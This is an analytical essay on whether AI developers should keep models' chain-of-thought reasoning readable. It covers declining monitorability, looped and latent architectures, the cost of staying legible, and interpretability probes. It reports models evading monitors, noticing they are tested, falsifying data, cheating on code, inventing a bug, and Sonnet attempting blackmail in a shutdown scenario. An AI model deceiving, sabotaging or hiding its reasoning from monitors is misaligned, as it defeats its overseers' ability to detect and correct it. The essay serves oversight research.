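A developer can reverse training pressure on the chain of thought, but that pressure does not explain the recent decline well. OpenAI's accidental grading of chains of thought affected several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, although it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It is also "fairly confident" that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought.

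In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives three other reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to separate what they train from what they leave alone. Models are also getting better at thinking about and manipulating their own reasoning. Finally, better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, makes models much more capable without any written reasoning.

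Pachocki says these problems are "not necessarily insurmountable". He hopes that a better understanding of how different training goals interact will lead to fixes, and he wants to combine reading the model's text with monitors that can access its internals.

In November, OpenAI published a study of how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models affect monitorability. As proxies, it measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and model-written data could increase models' control over what they write. The researchers, who included Pachocki, concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale up.

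They call both proxies imperfect. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that the study covers models from GPT-5 to Astra, and that in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. A rise in controllability from 16 to 61 percent therefore doesn't mean that evasion rose fourfold.

The study also qualifies two earlier statements. In the system card, OpenAI was "quite confident" that architecture did not explain the rise in controllability. It did not say the same about no-CoT capability, which the November study links to some architectural changes. The recurrent depth that Kahn (2026) and others reported could therefore have contributed to the jump in unwritten reasoning. Guan and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, but Astra's controllability, unlike that of earlier models, rose during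 it. These findings don't contradict each other because they concern different measures, but a developer should not assume that a reassuring result from one generation of models will hold for the next.

General capability is probably a large part of the explanation, and not only at OpenAI. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, although still legible and informative. But companies also share training methods, so a similar trend at all three does not prove it is unavoidable. OpenAI says it is still investigating why Astra can control its reasoning so well.

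### Which response follows

The causes suggested so far differ in how easily a developer can undo them.

| Cause | Can the developer undo it? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards or penalties for what the text says | Yes, by going back to an earlier checkpoint or retraining | Repair the model |
| Short reasoning | Partly, by paying for more computation | Use longer reasoning for risky work |
| Training data written by other models | Probably, in the next training run | Change the data and test again |
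| Greater hidden depth | In the next model | Change the design, with extra checks until then |
| Better pretraining | Only by accepting a less capable model | Discount the text, find other evidence, and slow down if there isn't enough |

If the cause of a decline in monitorability is reversible, the decline is a reason to reverse that cause rather than end the commitment. Even a partial recovery may be worthwhile. Astra's monitorability mostly recovers with longer chains of thought, so OpenAI could restore some of it by making the model reason for longer. This remedy is less dependable than it was in December 2025, because Astra used fewer reasoning tokens than Sol in the sabotage tests even when both had the same budget, and because it can write less when it detects that someone is reading its reasoning.

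If the cause is general capability, the developer has to stop counting the text as evidence of safety wherever the model no longer needs it. Suppose, for example, that before reading the text, a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model failed a test on purpose, and that its monitor never raises false alarms. If the monitor catches 99 percent of deliberate failures and flags nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. If it catches 11 percent and flags nothing, the chance falls only to 9 percent.

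If that monitor finds the words "I'll get this one wrong", the developer still learns as much as it would have from the better monitor. As monitorability declines, clean results stop being useful evidence long before alerts do. A developer can therefore remove the chain of thought from its safety case and still have good reason to keep it readable.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, provided an example when it evaluated Astra for the system card. In one simulated task, Astra falsified data in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for Sol. But in 41.1 percent of samples at one of the higher reasoning settings, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. Given this and the short time it had, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned. Apollo could not have reached that conclusion without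 reading the chain of thought.

A developer that removes the reasoning text from a safety case must find other evidence or hold the model back. For Astra, OpenAI relied on evidence of better behaviour. It released the model because its alignment tests showed that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. However, some of that evidence depends on monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The result would be the same if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol but the monitor was half as likely to notice. Weaker monitoring is probably not the whole explanation, since monitors read Astra's actions better than Sol's, but the number of flags can't show how much of the drop came from better behaviour.

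If other evidence can't fill the gap, the remaining option is to slow down, as Pachocki himself concludes. He writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety standards exist. His argument is strongest if monitorability is falling because models are becoming more capable, a cause that can't be reversed. In that case, each gain in capability reduces the oversight that justified the previous one.

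Ending the commitment would require proof that the text no longer adds anything, and none of this evidence provides it. Suppose, with invented numbers and equal false-alarm rates, that a monitor with the text catches 90 of 100 harmful acts and a monitor without it catches 70. For the next model, the figures are 80 and 75. Monitorability has fallen by 10 points, but the text still accounts for five catches, so dropping it would make oversight worse. The case for keeping the text disappears only when the two figures are equal for each important kind of misbehaviour, because an average could hide one kind that can still be detected only from the text.

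Greater general capability also raises the difficulty at which a model needs to write out its reasoning, but it doesn't remove the need. If the longest problem a model can solve without writing goes from four minutes to thirty, its written reasoning stops being useful for monitoring a twenty-minute task but may still be useful for one that takes a week. A developer that gave up readable reasoning because of the shorter task would also lose it for the longer one.

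### Degradation that a developer causes itself

A company that wants to escape its promise could let monitorability decline without breaking any rule. It could take steps that each have an ordinary commercial reason, such as training its next model on a lot of text written by other models, penalising long reasoning to save money, and letting its reviewers' preferences for polished answers affect the chain of thought.

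The company's motive is the wrong thing to examine, since outsiders could rarely prove that it wanted the decline, and a careless company would have done just as much damage as a cynical one. The cause is a better guide, but it can't decide the matter alone, because developers choose all four factors in OpenAI's November study. Even general capability rises as a result of a company's decision to train a stronger model. An exception for unavoidable decline could therefore cover almost everything or almost nothing, depending on whether the company was free not to build the model.

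A sounder rule is that a decline in monitorability never reduces a developer's obligations. When it falls below the agreed level, the developer should have to do more: have the model reason at greater length on risky tasks, add monitors that don't depend on the reasoning text, or keep the model in restricted use. A company then gains nothing by letting monitorability fall. Similarly, in contract law, a party generally can't escape an obligation by relying on a failure it caused.

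The commitment still has to allow an exit, because otherwise a company might have to keep producing text indefinitely that nobody can use. The company could end its commitment by showing that the text adds nothing to other forms of monitoring and that serious attempts at repair have failed. One obvious attempt to require is the extra training that Bakker and Anwar used to restore monitorability in their test models.

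A company that wants to justify leaving the commitment should also look for the conditions under which the model's reasoning text reveals the most. This is the opposite of elicitation in a sabotage test, where testers try to get the model to hide as well as it can. The conditions matter because Astra looks much less monitorable at medium reasoning effort than when OpenAI compares longer chains of thought, so a company could choose the measurement that supports the decision it already prefers. Models can also affect the result. When testers asked Astra to be less monitorable, monitors caught less of its cheating, but asking it to be more monitorable did not help.

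One objection is that heavier duties would punish companies for being honest. OpenAI published its bad results voluntarily and drew a lot of criticism. If publishing them had obliged it to restrict Astra, it might have tested or published less. This is a strong reason to make the measurements compulsory and fix the tests in advance, so that a company can't avoid the duties by not testing. It doesn't justify letting the promise lapse, because that would reward the company for the decline in monitorability.

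OpenAI has accepted part of this reasoning. In the Astra card, it promised not to accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways of showing that a model's alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports that the new model evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than Astra in some tests, although monitors that also see its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Because OpenAI did not say where the limit was, outsiders can't tell whether that release was within it.

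## Capability gaps as a reason to leave the commitment

A developer may want to leave the commitment while its models' reasoning is still informative, because models that reason out of sight have become cheaper to run or more capable. With this performance gap, the developer gives up more money or capability by keeping reasoning readable. In a reading gap, the model still writes plain English, but the reasoning is less useful because its readers can't follow the argument, much as most people can't follow a research paper in mathematics.

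### What looping gains at equal cost

Running 20 layers twice takes about as much computing power as running 40 layers once, so a looped model can beat an ordinary model of the same size, as in the best-known results, without using computing power more efficiently.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model trained on about 800 billion tokens with an average of 32 loops through its middle blocks. On most standard tests it did about as well as OLMo-7B, an ordinary open model with twice as many parameters. But training Huginn took nearly as much computing power per token as training a 32-billion-parameter model would. Multiplying that larger size by the number of tokens puts its total training compute at about one and a half times OLMo-7B's. Huginn was much better at school maths problems, solving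 up to 42 percent against OLMo-7B's 7 percent, but its training data leaned heavily towards maths and code, so looping may not explain all of the improvement.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* that Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, using four passes, match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. Four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much computing power as one pass through 10.4 billion, so Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that the larger Ouro should be compared with a model of roughly that size. By that standard, Ouro reduces memory use without reducing computation.

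Gao and colleagues note that a company with more computing power for training usually does better to add parameters than to add passes through the same layers. They designed their own model, Loopie, to overcome this. It runs each layer twice and is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token (2 billion out of 20 billion). The ordinary model they compared it with used 3 billion out of 30 billion. Loopie trailed at first but moved ahead after about 600 billion tokens of training. Each training step took both models about the same time, although Loopie did roughly 42 percent more arithmetic, because storing fewer layers freed memory and let the chips process larger batches more efficiently. This saves money for a company that pays for chips by the hour, but the saving comes from better use of the hardware. One commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's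 recurrent architecture?* called the improvement "not world-changing".

*SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, made a stricter comparison between ordinary and looped models. It closely matched their computing power per token, number of parameters, and memory for earlier tokens. One of the ordinary models has 12 layers. Its looped counterpart runs the middle six twice, so each token goes through 18 layers of computation. To offset the extra computation, the researchers narrowed the layers from 1,280 numbers per token to 1,056, then restored the lost parameters by raising the number of experts in each layer from 192 to 288.

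The looped design predicted text equally well with 6.8 to 18 percent less training compute across models with up to 54 billion parameters. The advantage grew with scale, and two passes worked better than three or four. An earlier estimate by Schwethelm and colleagues, which *SMELT* cites, suggests why each extra pass helps less. In models without mixture-of-experts layers, running a block *r* times is equivalent to having about *r*^0.46 separate blocks. Two passes are therefore equivalent to about 1.38 blocks and four to about 1.89, although they take as much compute to run as two and four separate blocks.

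The low number of passes helps oversight, but it may not last. *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies two reasons why further passes fail in mixture-of-experts models. The internal numbers become unstable, and the model keeps using the same experts. With both problems fixed, a 700-million-parameter model did best with five passes at nearly equal computing power. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell from 18.36 to 16.54, and its average accuracy on other tests rose by less than one percentage point. This model is very small, but the evidence for stopping at two passes also comes from models far below frontier scale.

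Looped models can also take more time, memory and computing power to run. Each extra pass adds delay and, in standard implementations, needs its own stored data for earlier tokens (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), a looped model with 1.3 billion parameters matched an ordinary one with 2.9 billion on reasoning tests when both were trained with the same amount of compute, but it used more computing power to answer and did worse overall.

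Kahn wrote that studies had shown looped models matching ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. He named no study, and none of these results supports that range. That range looks more like a reduction in parameters, since Ouro has about two-thirds fewer than the models it matches. In the strictest of these comparisons, training took at most 18 percent less computing power.

Even that comparison doesn't account for the possibility that a model that reasons internally might also write less. If a looped model cost twice as much per token but needed only a third as many tokens, it would do the task for two-thirds of the price. A developer should count this saving, but this part of the gain also leaves the monitor with less text to read.

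The evidence is weaker for continuous-thought models such as Coconut, because the public ones are too small to show what a frontier version would gain. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes that their hidden steps still take up space in the model's context, as written words do, whereas extra passes through the layers don't. Any saving therefore has to come from fitting more reasoning into each step. Geiping and colleagues tested a related method with Huginn, starting each token's passes from the previous token's final hidden state. This reduced the average number of passes needed by only one or two, and it created a hidden chain that could continue from token to token without a fixed limit.

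### The monitorability tax

A company may pay a monitorability tax even when no latent design is available. Guan and colleagues found a trade-off in which the tax is the extra cost of running a smaller model for longer instead of a larger one briefly.

The cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its active parameters multiplied by the tokens it writes. If a model with 100 billion active parameters solves a problem in 2,000 tokens and a model with 40 billion needs 8,000, the smaller model costs about 60 percent more to run. The customer may also wait longer, because the smaller model writes four times as many tokens.

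Whether a company can bear such a tax depends on its rivals. In this illustration, all the numbers are invented. A task costs 50 cents to run without the tax, and the company needs another 10 cents for research. If the tax is *t*, the company can survive as long as

0.50 × (1 + *t*) + 0.10 ≤ the price it can charge.

| Situation | Highest price the company can charge | Largest tax it can bear |
|---|---|---|
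| It pays the tax alone, but rivals keep their prices up | $1.00 | 80% |
| Every company pays the tax under a shared rule | $2.00 | 280% |
| A rival defects and cuts its price | $0.65 | 10% |

Rivals might keep their prices up because customers want more than all the companies together can supply. If every company follows the same rule, they can all raise prices until customers decide that the work isn't worth it. But if a rival abandons the commitment and passes its savings on to customers, the committed company has to match its price. The committed company can afford a 60 percent tax in the first two situations but would be ruined by it in the third, even though the technology is the same.

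The illustration covers only a gap in cost. If hidden reasoning let a model do valuable work that no readable model could do at any price, a company could not close that gap by accepting lower profits. No published comparison of looped models shows such a gap.

### Whether a rival's lead releases a developer

If a rival drops the commitment and pulls ahead, the committed developer may argue that it has to follow, because a company that falls behind can't influence how others build the strongest models. This argument assumes that the world is safer if the company stays ahead. Losing customers is evidence that the company can't compete, but it doesn't show that winning them back would make anyone safer.

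Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rival's opaque model has a 4 percent chance of causing a serious accident each year. The developer's own model has a 1 percent chance while its reasoning is readable and a 3 percent chance once it isn't. If the risks add up, switching to unreadable reasoning raises the total by two percentage points. The switch improves safety only if it lowers the rival's risk by more than that, perhaps because the rival loses customers or copies the developer's better practices. This could happen, but the developer should have to show that it is likely. The readable reasoning it wants to give up may also have been its best grounds for claiming to be safer than the rival.

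To justify leaving the commitment, the rival's lead also has to come from its hidden reasoning. If the lead comes from better training data instead, the developer could catch up without leaving the commitment. Based on the published figures, looping alone is unlikely to explain a large lead.

Developers can get some of the commercial advantages of hidden reasoning without adopting it. Kahn mentions that hidden reasoning makes a model harder to distil, which means competitors have more difficulty training a smaller model on its outputs. But a company can withhold written reasoning from customers and still let its own monitors read it. Kahn also describes Prefix Sliding, which keeps the original prompt and the latest few thousand reasoning tokens but discards many of those in between. He lists it among the methods that can destroy some of the chain of thought, but a monitor could read the text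 as the model writes it, or the developer could store a copy.

Any company can use a rival's lead as an excuse, and several experts told Kahn they worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. They feared that OpenAI's use of looping would make the technique normal and that others would copy and extend it. Daniel Kokotajlo shares this fear, so he urged OpenAI to lead work on a common standard, which he hoped would stop the decline or, better, start a "race to the top".

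The illustration shows why a standard could help, because it would raise the tax companies can bear from 10 percent to 280 percent. For a race to the top, customers and governments would also have to be able to tell which models are easier to monitor. This is a good reason for the technical specifications Kokotajlo asks for, since political will alone would not make the models comparable.

When a rival abandons legible reasoning, the remaining companies should first try to enforce the standard or bring the rival back. If one departure released everyone, any company could end the standard by leaving. But if the defector keeps a large lead and nobody can restrain it, holding the others to the full standard, despite the capability they lose by it, may let the defector take the market. A limited relaxation may then be better than letting every committed company fail.

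### When people can't follow the text

Developers already use AI monitors to read much of what models write, because models write far more than people could check. Oversight could continue even if models' arguments become too hard for people to follow, as long as the monitors can still follow them.

There is some evidence that weaker monitors can oversee stronger models. OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-4o could read the chain of thought of o3-mini, a stronger model, and catch it cheating on coding tasks. Guan and colleagues later found that a weak monitor oversaw a stronger model better when the monitor reasoned for longer, and that the extra reasoning helped more if the monitor could see the stronger model's chain of thought. In the Astra tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was worse at monitoring Astra than a copy of itself, but mostly because Astra wrote less, so the tests don't show whether Sol could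 follow what Astra wrote.

These results cover fairly small gaps in ability. A monitor can also recognise some misbehaviour without understanding the model's mathematics, such as when the model writes "Let's hack". But suppose a model designing an encryption system writes that it chose a constant to make the system faster. If the constant also creates a weakness, the sentence looks innocent to any reader who couldn't have found the weakness on their own.

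A monitor as capable as the model might find the weakness, but developers would have much the same reasons to distrust both, especially if the monitor were a copy of the model. An older, weaker monitor is easier to trust but more likely to miss the weakness. Korbak and colleagues suggest that monitors could be reasoning models themselves, or could question the model they are watching. Questioning seems useful when the monitor can't follow the model's reasoning, because it can ask for a simpler explanation and check its parts. It offers less protection against a model that gives a simple but misleading answer.

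A commenter on the Astra post describes a more extreme gap. If AIs could quickly learn from one another's discoveries, they might develop new concepts and even languages of their own. Their reasoning could still consist of ordinary tokens, but readers who had not learned those concepts could not translate it.

People who rely on AI monitors also have to judge the monitors. They can't check a monitor's verdict on an argument they don't understand, so they need test cases with known answers. Researchers could plant misbehaviour in a set of transcripts and give the same set to monitors from several generations. If the newest monitor caught 95 percent of it, the one before 90 and the one before that 75, developers could estimate how quickly oversight fails as a monitor falls behind. Using the same transcripts would avoid the confusion in the Astra tests, where the two models wrote different amounts.

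If people can't follow a model's reasoning in English, that is a poor argument for latent reasoning, because they won't be able to follow its hidden states either. It does justify trusting the text less. If neither people nor their monitors could learn anything from the text, the monitorability tax would bring no benefit, and a developer could reasonably stop accepting it. But the developer would then need some other form of oversight before using the model.

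### How large a gap, and how to measure it

One way to judge a performance gap is to convert it into time. Suppose a company quadruples its training compute every year. If a latent design needs only a fraction *f* of the compute that a readable one needs, it is worth a head start of 12 × log₄(1/*f*) months. For simplicity, the table applies the same fraction to the cost of running the model.

| Saving from hidden reasoning | Tax on staying readable | Head start |
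|---|---|---|
| 18%, the highest figure in *SMELT* | 22% | Under 2 months |
| 50%, the low end of the press claim | 100% | 6 months |
| 67%, or threefold efficiency | 200% | 9 to 10 months |
| 90%, or tenfold efficiency | 900% | 20 months |

Delaney and colleagues collected guesses about how much future latent reasoning would save, and the median was tenfold. One of these researchers expects latent reasoning to win out once the savings exceed roughly threefold. Measured savings are far below both figures.

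A capability lead of two months is too small to justify giving up a major safeguard, since a company can lose that much time to an ordinary delay. A lead of a year or more would be a serious argument for relaxing the commitment if it came from hidden reasoning, readable methods could not close it, and a shared rule could not limit it. The exact threshold is a matter of judgment and should also depend on oversight, because even a large gap doesn't make a model safe to use if nobody can detect its sabotage.

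The relaxation could be small. If two passes remain the best choice with equal compute, as the *SMELT* results suggest, a commitment that allowed two passes would give companies most of the available gain while adding little hidden depth. If five or more passes prove worthwhile in large models, companies would again be under pressure to leave the commitment, and they would need new evidence about oversight before using more than two.

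A company can estimate the gap by training matched pairs of small models at several sizes and projecting the trend, as *SMELT* did, so it doesn't need to build a latent model at frontier scale. The training runs have to be long enough, because shorter ones can favor the wrong design. Loopie was behind the ordinary model it was compared with for the first 600 billion tokens, then moved ahead. Gao and colleagues compared two ways of looping, one that repeats each layer before moving on and one that repeats the whole stack. The first was slightly worse until about 1.2 trillion tokens and then overtook the second.

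Another method is to vary the number of passes in an existing looped model and see where the gains stop. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, going from one pass to five raised the average score from 36.6 to 46.9. This method can exaggerate the benefit of looping, because a model trained to use many passes does badly when limited to one. Partway through training, Huginn scored 34.0 percent on an easy science test with one pass and 53.6 percent with 32, while a twin trained with one pass scored 46.4 percent. The gain from looping was therefore about 20 points when measured against Huginn's own one-pass score and about 7 when measured against the twin's, and even the smaller figure isn't adjusted for the extra computing power.

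Korbak and colleagues recommend testing what existing models can do in a single pass on difficult reasoning and agentic tasks. These tests can't measure how much capability a new architecture would add, but they show which tasks already need little written reasoning. A company can measure the extra cost of keeping reasoning legible directly by running its smaller models for longer until they match the performance of its larger ones, then comparing what each costs to run.

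Any of these estimates could be wrong at frontier scale. A company should publish its estimate before a rival's release gives it a reason to want a large estimate, and state in advance which results would change its mind. If the rival's model is then much cheaper or more capable than predicted, outsiders can at least see how much of the gap the company had expected hidden reasoning to cause.

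## Whether interpretability tools can replace readable reasoning

A developer that wants the efficiency of hidden reasoning could try to keep its oversight by reading the model's internal numbers instead of its text. The Frontier Model Forum anticipated this option when it preferred readable reasoning until interpretability offers "similar levels of insight". Applying that standard requires deciding what to compare and how close the results must be, which depends on what the tools can do.

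### Ways to read a model's internal state

At each token, every layer of a transformer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers have three main ways to extract information from it.

A probe is a small classifier, often little more than a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. To build one for lying, researchers collect activations from many runs in which they know whether the model lied, then adjust the weights until the sum is high for lies and low for everything else. Probes take little enough compute to run all the time, but each one detects only what its builders trained it to detect. Someone monitoring a probe for lying would not learn, even by accident, that the model was copying itself to another server. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), adds that a probe may pick up information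 that the model encodes but never uses.

Another method projects the activation onto words. In its last step, a transformer turns its final activation into a score for every token it could write next. The logit lens applies that step to an activation from an earlier layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. It needs no labelled examples, but it gives mostly nonsense in early layers, where the model represents things differently. Gurnee and colleagues correct for this with what they call the Jacobian lens:

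1. Measure how a small change in an activation at one layer would change the model's final activations, both at that token and at later ones.
2. Average the result over many tokens and 1,000 ordinary prompts. This gives one matrix, *J*, for each layer.
3. Multiply a new activation by *J* and apply the model's last step, which produces a ranked list of tokens.

The list contains words that this activation tends to make the model say at some point, whether or not it says them this time. It doesn't show how the model relates those words. For example, "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries, and "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear without any connection between them. The word "deceive" could mean that the model plans to deceive the user or that it suspects the user of deceiving it.

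Researchers can also train a language model to describe activations in sentences. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains the best-known version, the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic. One model writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimizes the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Sentences can express relations that a list of words can't, and researchers don't have to choose in advance what to look for.

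This training rewards a description for producing a close copy of the activations, which a false description can also do. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) says researchers usually score the finished tool in much the same way, by how much of the variation in the activations the copies capture. *From Correlation to Cause* reports that the descriptions contain verifiably false claims about the text the model has just read, and that further training does not make them less common.

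### Recovering English from a cipher

A model that reasoned in cipher gives the clearest sign that these readings can recover reasoning nobody can read. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained an open 70-billion-parameter model to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, and then answer in plain English. The model correctly answered 72 percent of 50 questions that take several steps. To name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, for example, it had to get from Sally Ride to California to Sacramento.

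Fang and Marks applied the logit lens at layer 58, where its readings best matched the English, and kept only the confident readings. For a question about the US president in 1905, they got fragments such as "Roosevelt was indeed born New York City". They told a small language model only that the transcript was corrupted, and it turned the fragments into a readable paragraph. A larger model compared this paragraph with the true reasoning. Fang and Marks judged the accuracy of these reconstructions substantial.

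ROT-13 is an easy case because each scrambled word corresponds to one English word. Fang and Marks also point out that they taught the cipher through light extra training on translations of the model's own English reasoning. The model may therefore have kept working in English internally. A private code that developed during reinforcement learning could be more complex and might not map onto English words at all.

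### Written and latent reasoning side by side

The cipher model still wrote a token for each piece of its reasoning, whereas designs like Coconut replace the text with a few hidden states. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, from August 2026, directly compares monitors of written and latent reasoning.

The researchers used four versions of one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. One answered immediately, one wrote out its reasoning, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned in hidden states. CODI learned by imitating a model that wrote its steps down. SIM-CoT learned the same way but also had a decoder trained to turn each hidden state back into the matching written step.

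The monitor had to judge whether a hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is 1020", had changed the model's answer. The researchers could check this because they also ran every question without the hint. They used correct hints so that a monitor couldn't succeed just by noticing that the answer matched the hint, since the model might have reached that answer anyway. Not all the models followed hints at first, so the researchers trained them further. After that, the latent models solved about 54 percent of the maths problems without a hint and about 94 percent with one.

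The study scores monitors by AUROC, which is the chance that a monitor ranks a random answer that was hint-driven as more suspicious than a random one that was not. A monitor that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

Written reasoning helped monitors on maths questions because a model that took the hint often wrote working that contradicted its answer. The answer contradicted the last step of the working in 79 percent of hint-driven cases and 4 percent of the others. On common-sense questions, the researchers instead measured how often the reasoning failed to mention the chosen option, which happened in 26 percent of hint-driven cases and 7 percent of the others. A model can write a plausible case for almost any option, and the written reasoning gave monitors no advantage on these questions.

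For the latent models, the researchers turned the hidden states into words with the logit lens and trained a monitor on the results. The monitor did about as well on maths as one trained on real written reasoning. On common-sense questions, the logit lens produced mostly short, unreadable tokens. SIM-CoT's decoder, which was built for this purpose, did not improve the scores on either task and produced the same empty phrase about "People" for every common-sense question. These results give little support to the argument that hidden states will be easier to interpret than text.

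A probe did best in most comparisons, but it read the model's activations at the answer rather than during the reasoning, so it can flag a suspicious answer without showing how the model reached it. When the researchers restricted the probe to the latent reasoning, it still did better on maths than monitors that read the translated text. On common-sense questions, its advantage was smaller and scores were generally lower.

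The researchers then tested the monitors on question sets that were not in their training data. The table shows the AUROC on these new questions, with the change from the AUROC on familiar questions in brackets.

| Model | Monitor | New maths problems | New common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Trained on the text | 0.89 (−0.03) | 0.64 (−0.04) |
| Written reasoning | Probe | 0.91 (0.00) | 0.76 (−0.05) |
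| CODI | Trained on logit-lens readings | 0.83 (−0.06) | 0.63 (−0.14) |
| CODI | Probe | 0.87 (−0.03) | 0.74 (−0.17) |
| SIM-CoT | Trained on logit-lens readings | 0.79 (−0.10) | 0.57 (−0.20) |
| SIM-CoT | Probe | 0.85 (−0.05) | 0.53 (−0.25) |

On new common-sense questions, the SIM-CoT probe was barely better than guessing. CODI's logit-lens monitor almost matched the monitor of written text, but only because both performed poorly.

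The researchers conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was written or latent. That is a fair reading of their results, and it is encouraging for anyone who hopes to replace readable reasoning with interpretability tools. But the models are tiny, and the researchers tested only one simple behaviour, which they had deliberately trained in. They note that in earlier work, removing the hidden states did not make latent models worse at this kind of question, so the tools may have found little in those states because little reasoning was taking place there.

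### What extra loops can remove from the text

Looped models still write a chain of thought, which may remain useful. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested whether the chain of thought becomes less informative as the number of loops grows. They did not try to read the models' hidden states, but their results show what a tool that did would have to recover.

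They used the two Ouro models because anyone running them can change the number of loops. Each model did eight tasks at its default of four loops, then at six and eight loops. In five tasks, the user offered a correct guess at the answer. In the other three, the prompt contained an extra condition that the model should take into account. A monitor read the chain of thought and judged whether it showed the model using this information. In some runs, the prompt told the model to conceal that it had used the information.

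The score adjusts for runs in which the model would have succeeded without the guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 40 percent of questions correctly without the guess and 80 percent with it. At least half of its successes with the guess are then due to the guess. If the monitor flags a quarter of all successes with the guess, the score is 50 percent, because the monitor flagged half the minimum it should have.

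When the prompt told the smaller model to conceal its use of the guess, increasing the loops from four to eight lowered the score from 77.9 to 41.8 percent on logic, from 40.8 to 23.6 percent on science and from 54.4 to 43.6 percent on engineering. The larger model also became harder to monitor on these tasks. Scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable.

Neither shorter reasoning nor worse performance explained the decline. In one logic puzzle, the chain of thought referred to the user's guess 22 times with four loops, six times with six loops and never with eight, although the model gave the same answer. So a monitor that checks only for unusually short reasoning could miss this kind of decline.

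Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which loops twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When told to conceal, Nanbeige averaged 78.8 percent across the tasks, while the ordinary models ranged from 66.2 to 79.3. This is weak evidence because the models differ in training data and much else, but it gives no reason to think two loops make a model's text unusually hard to monitor.

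The same puzzles, run with eight loops, would make a good test for an interpretability tool. Researchers could check whether the tool finds the guess in the activations when the text no longer mentions it. If it does, the tool recovers information that looping removed from the text. However, eight loops is twice Ouro's default, and these models are far smaller than the ones a commitment would cover.

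### Unspoken words in Claude

Some evidence comes from much larger models. Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens on several of Anthropic's Claude models. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails that revealed an executive's affair and his plan to shut the model down. While the model was still reading, the lens listed "leverage" and the first part of "blackmail". It also listed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the scenario as a test.

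To check this, the researchers removed the parts of the activations linked to such words. Sonnet then wrote that it was in a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing what the lens had found also changed what the model did.

In a separate audit, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and switched to inventing one. The lens listed "panic" as the model made the switch, then "fake" before its text had mentioned deception.

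The lens also detected flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into models. When they gave 40 ordinary coding requests to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "fake" and "secretly" ranked highly in the lens's readings at the start of its answers. Almost no such words appeared for a normal version of the model. Another model secretly tried to please the automated judges used in its training. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readings even on unrelated questions, but never in those of a comparison model. Neither word appeared with the ordinary logit lens.

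These results are impressive because the visible text on those ordinary requests contained nothing for a monitor to find. But the researchers already knew what was wrong with the models, so they knew which words to look for. The examples also don't give a false-alarm rate for everyday work, where the word "fake" could come up whenever a model helps a bank detect fraud or writes a detective story.

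The lens reads only a small part of the model, which never explained more than 10 percent of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions explained. When the researchers heavily suppressed this part, the model still wrote fluently but could answer almost no questions that required several unwritten steps. This suggests that flexible hidden reasoning depends on the part the lens can read, much as long reasoning in an ordinary model depends on the written text. A complicated plan might therefore be hard to keep out of the readings. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all misaligned reasoning passes through this part, and they warn that a well-practised misbehaviour might become automatic and bypass it.

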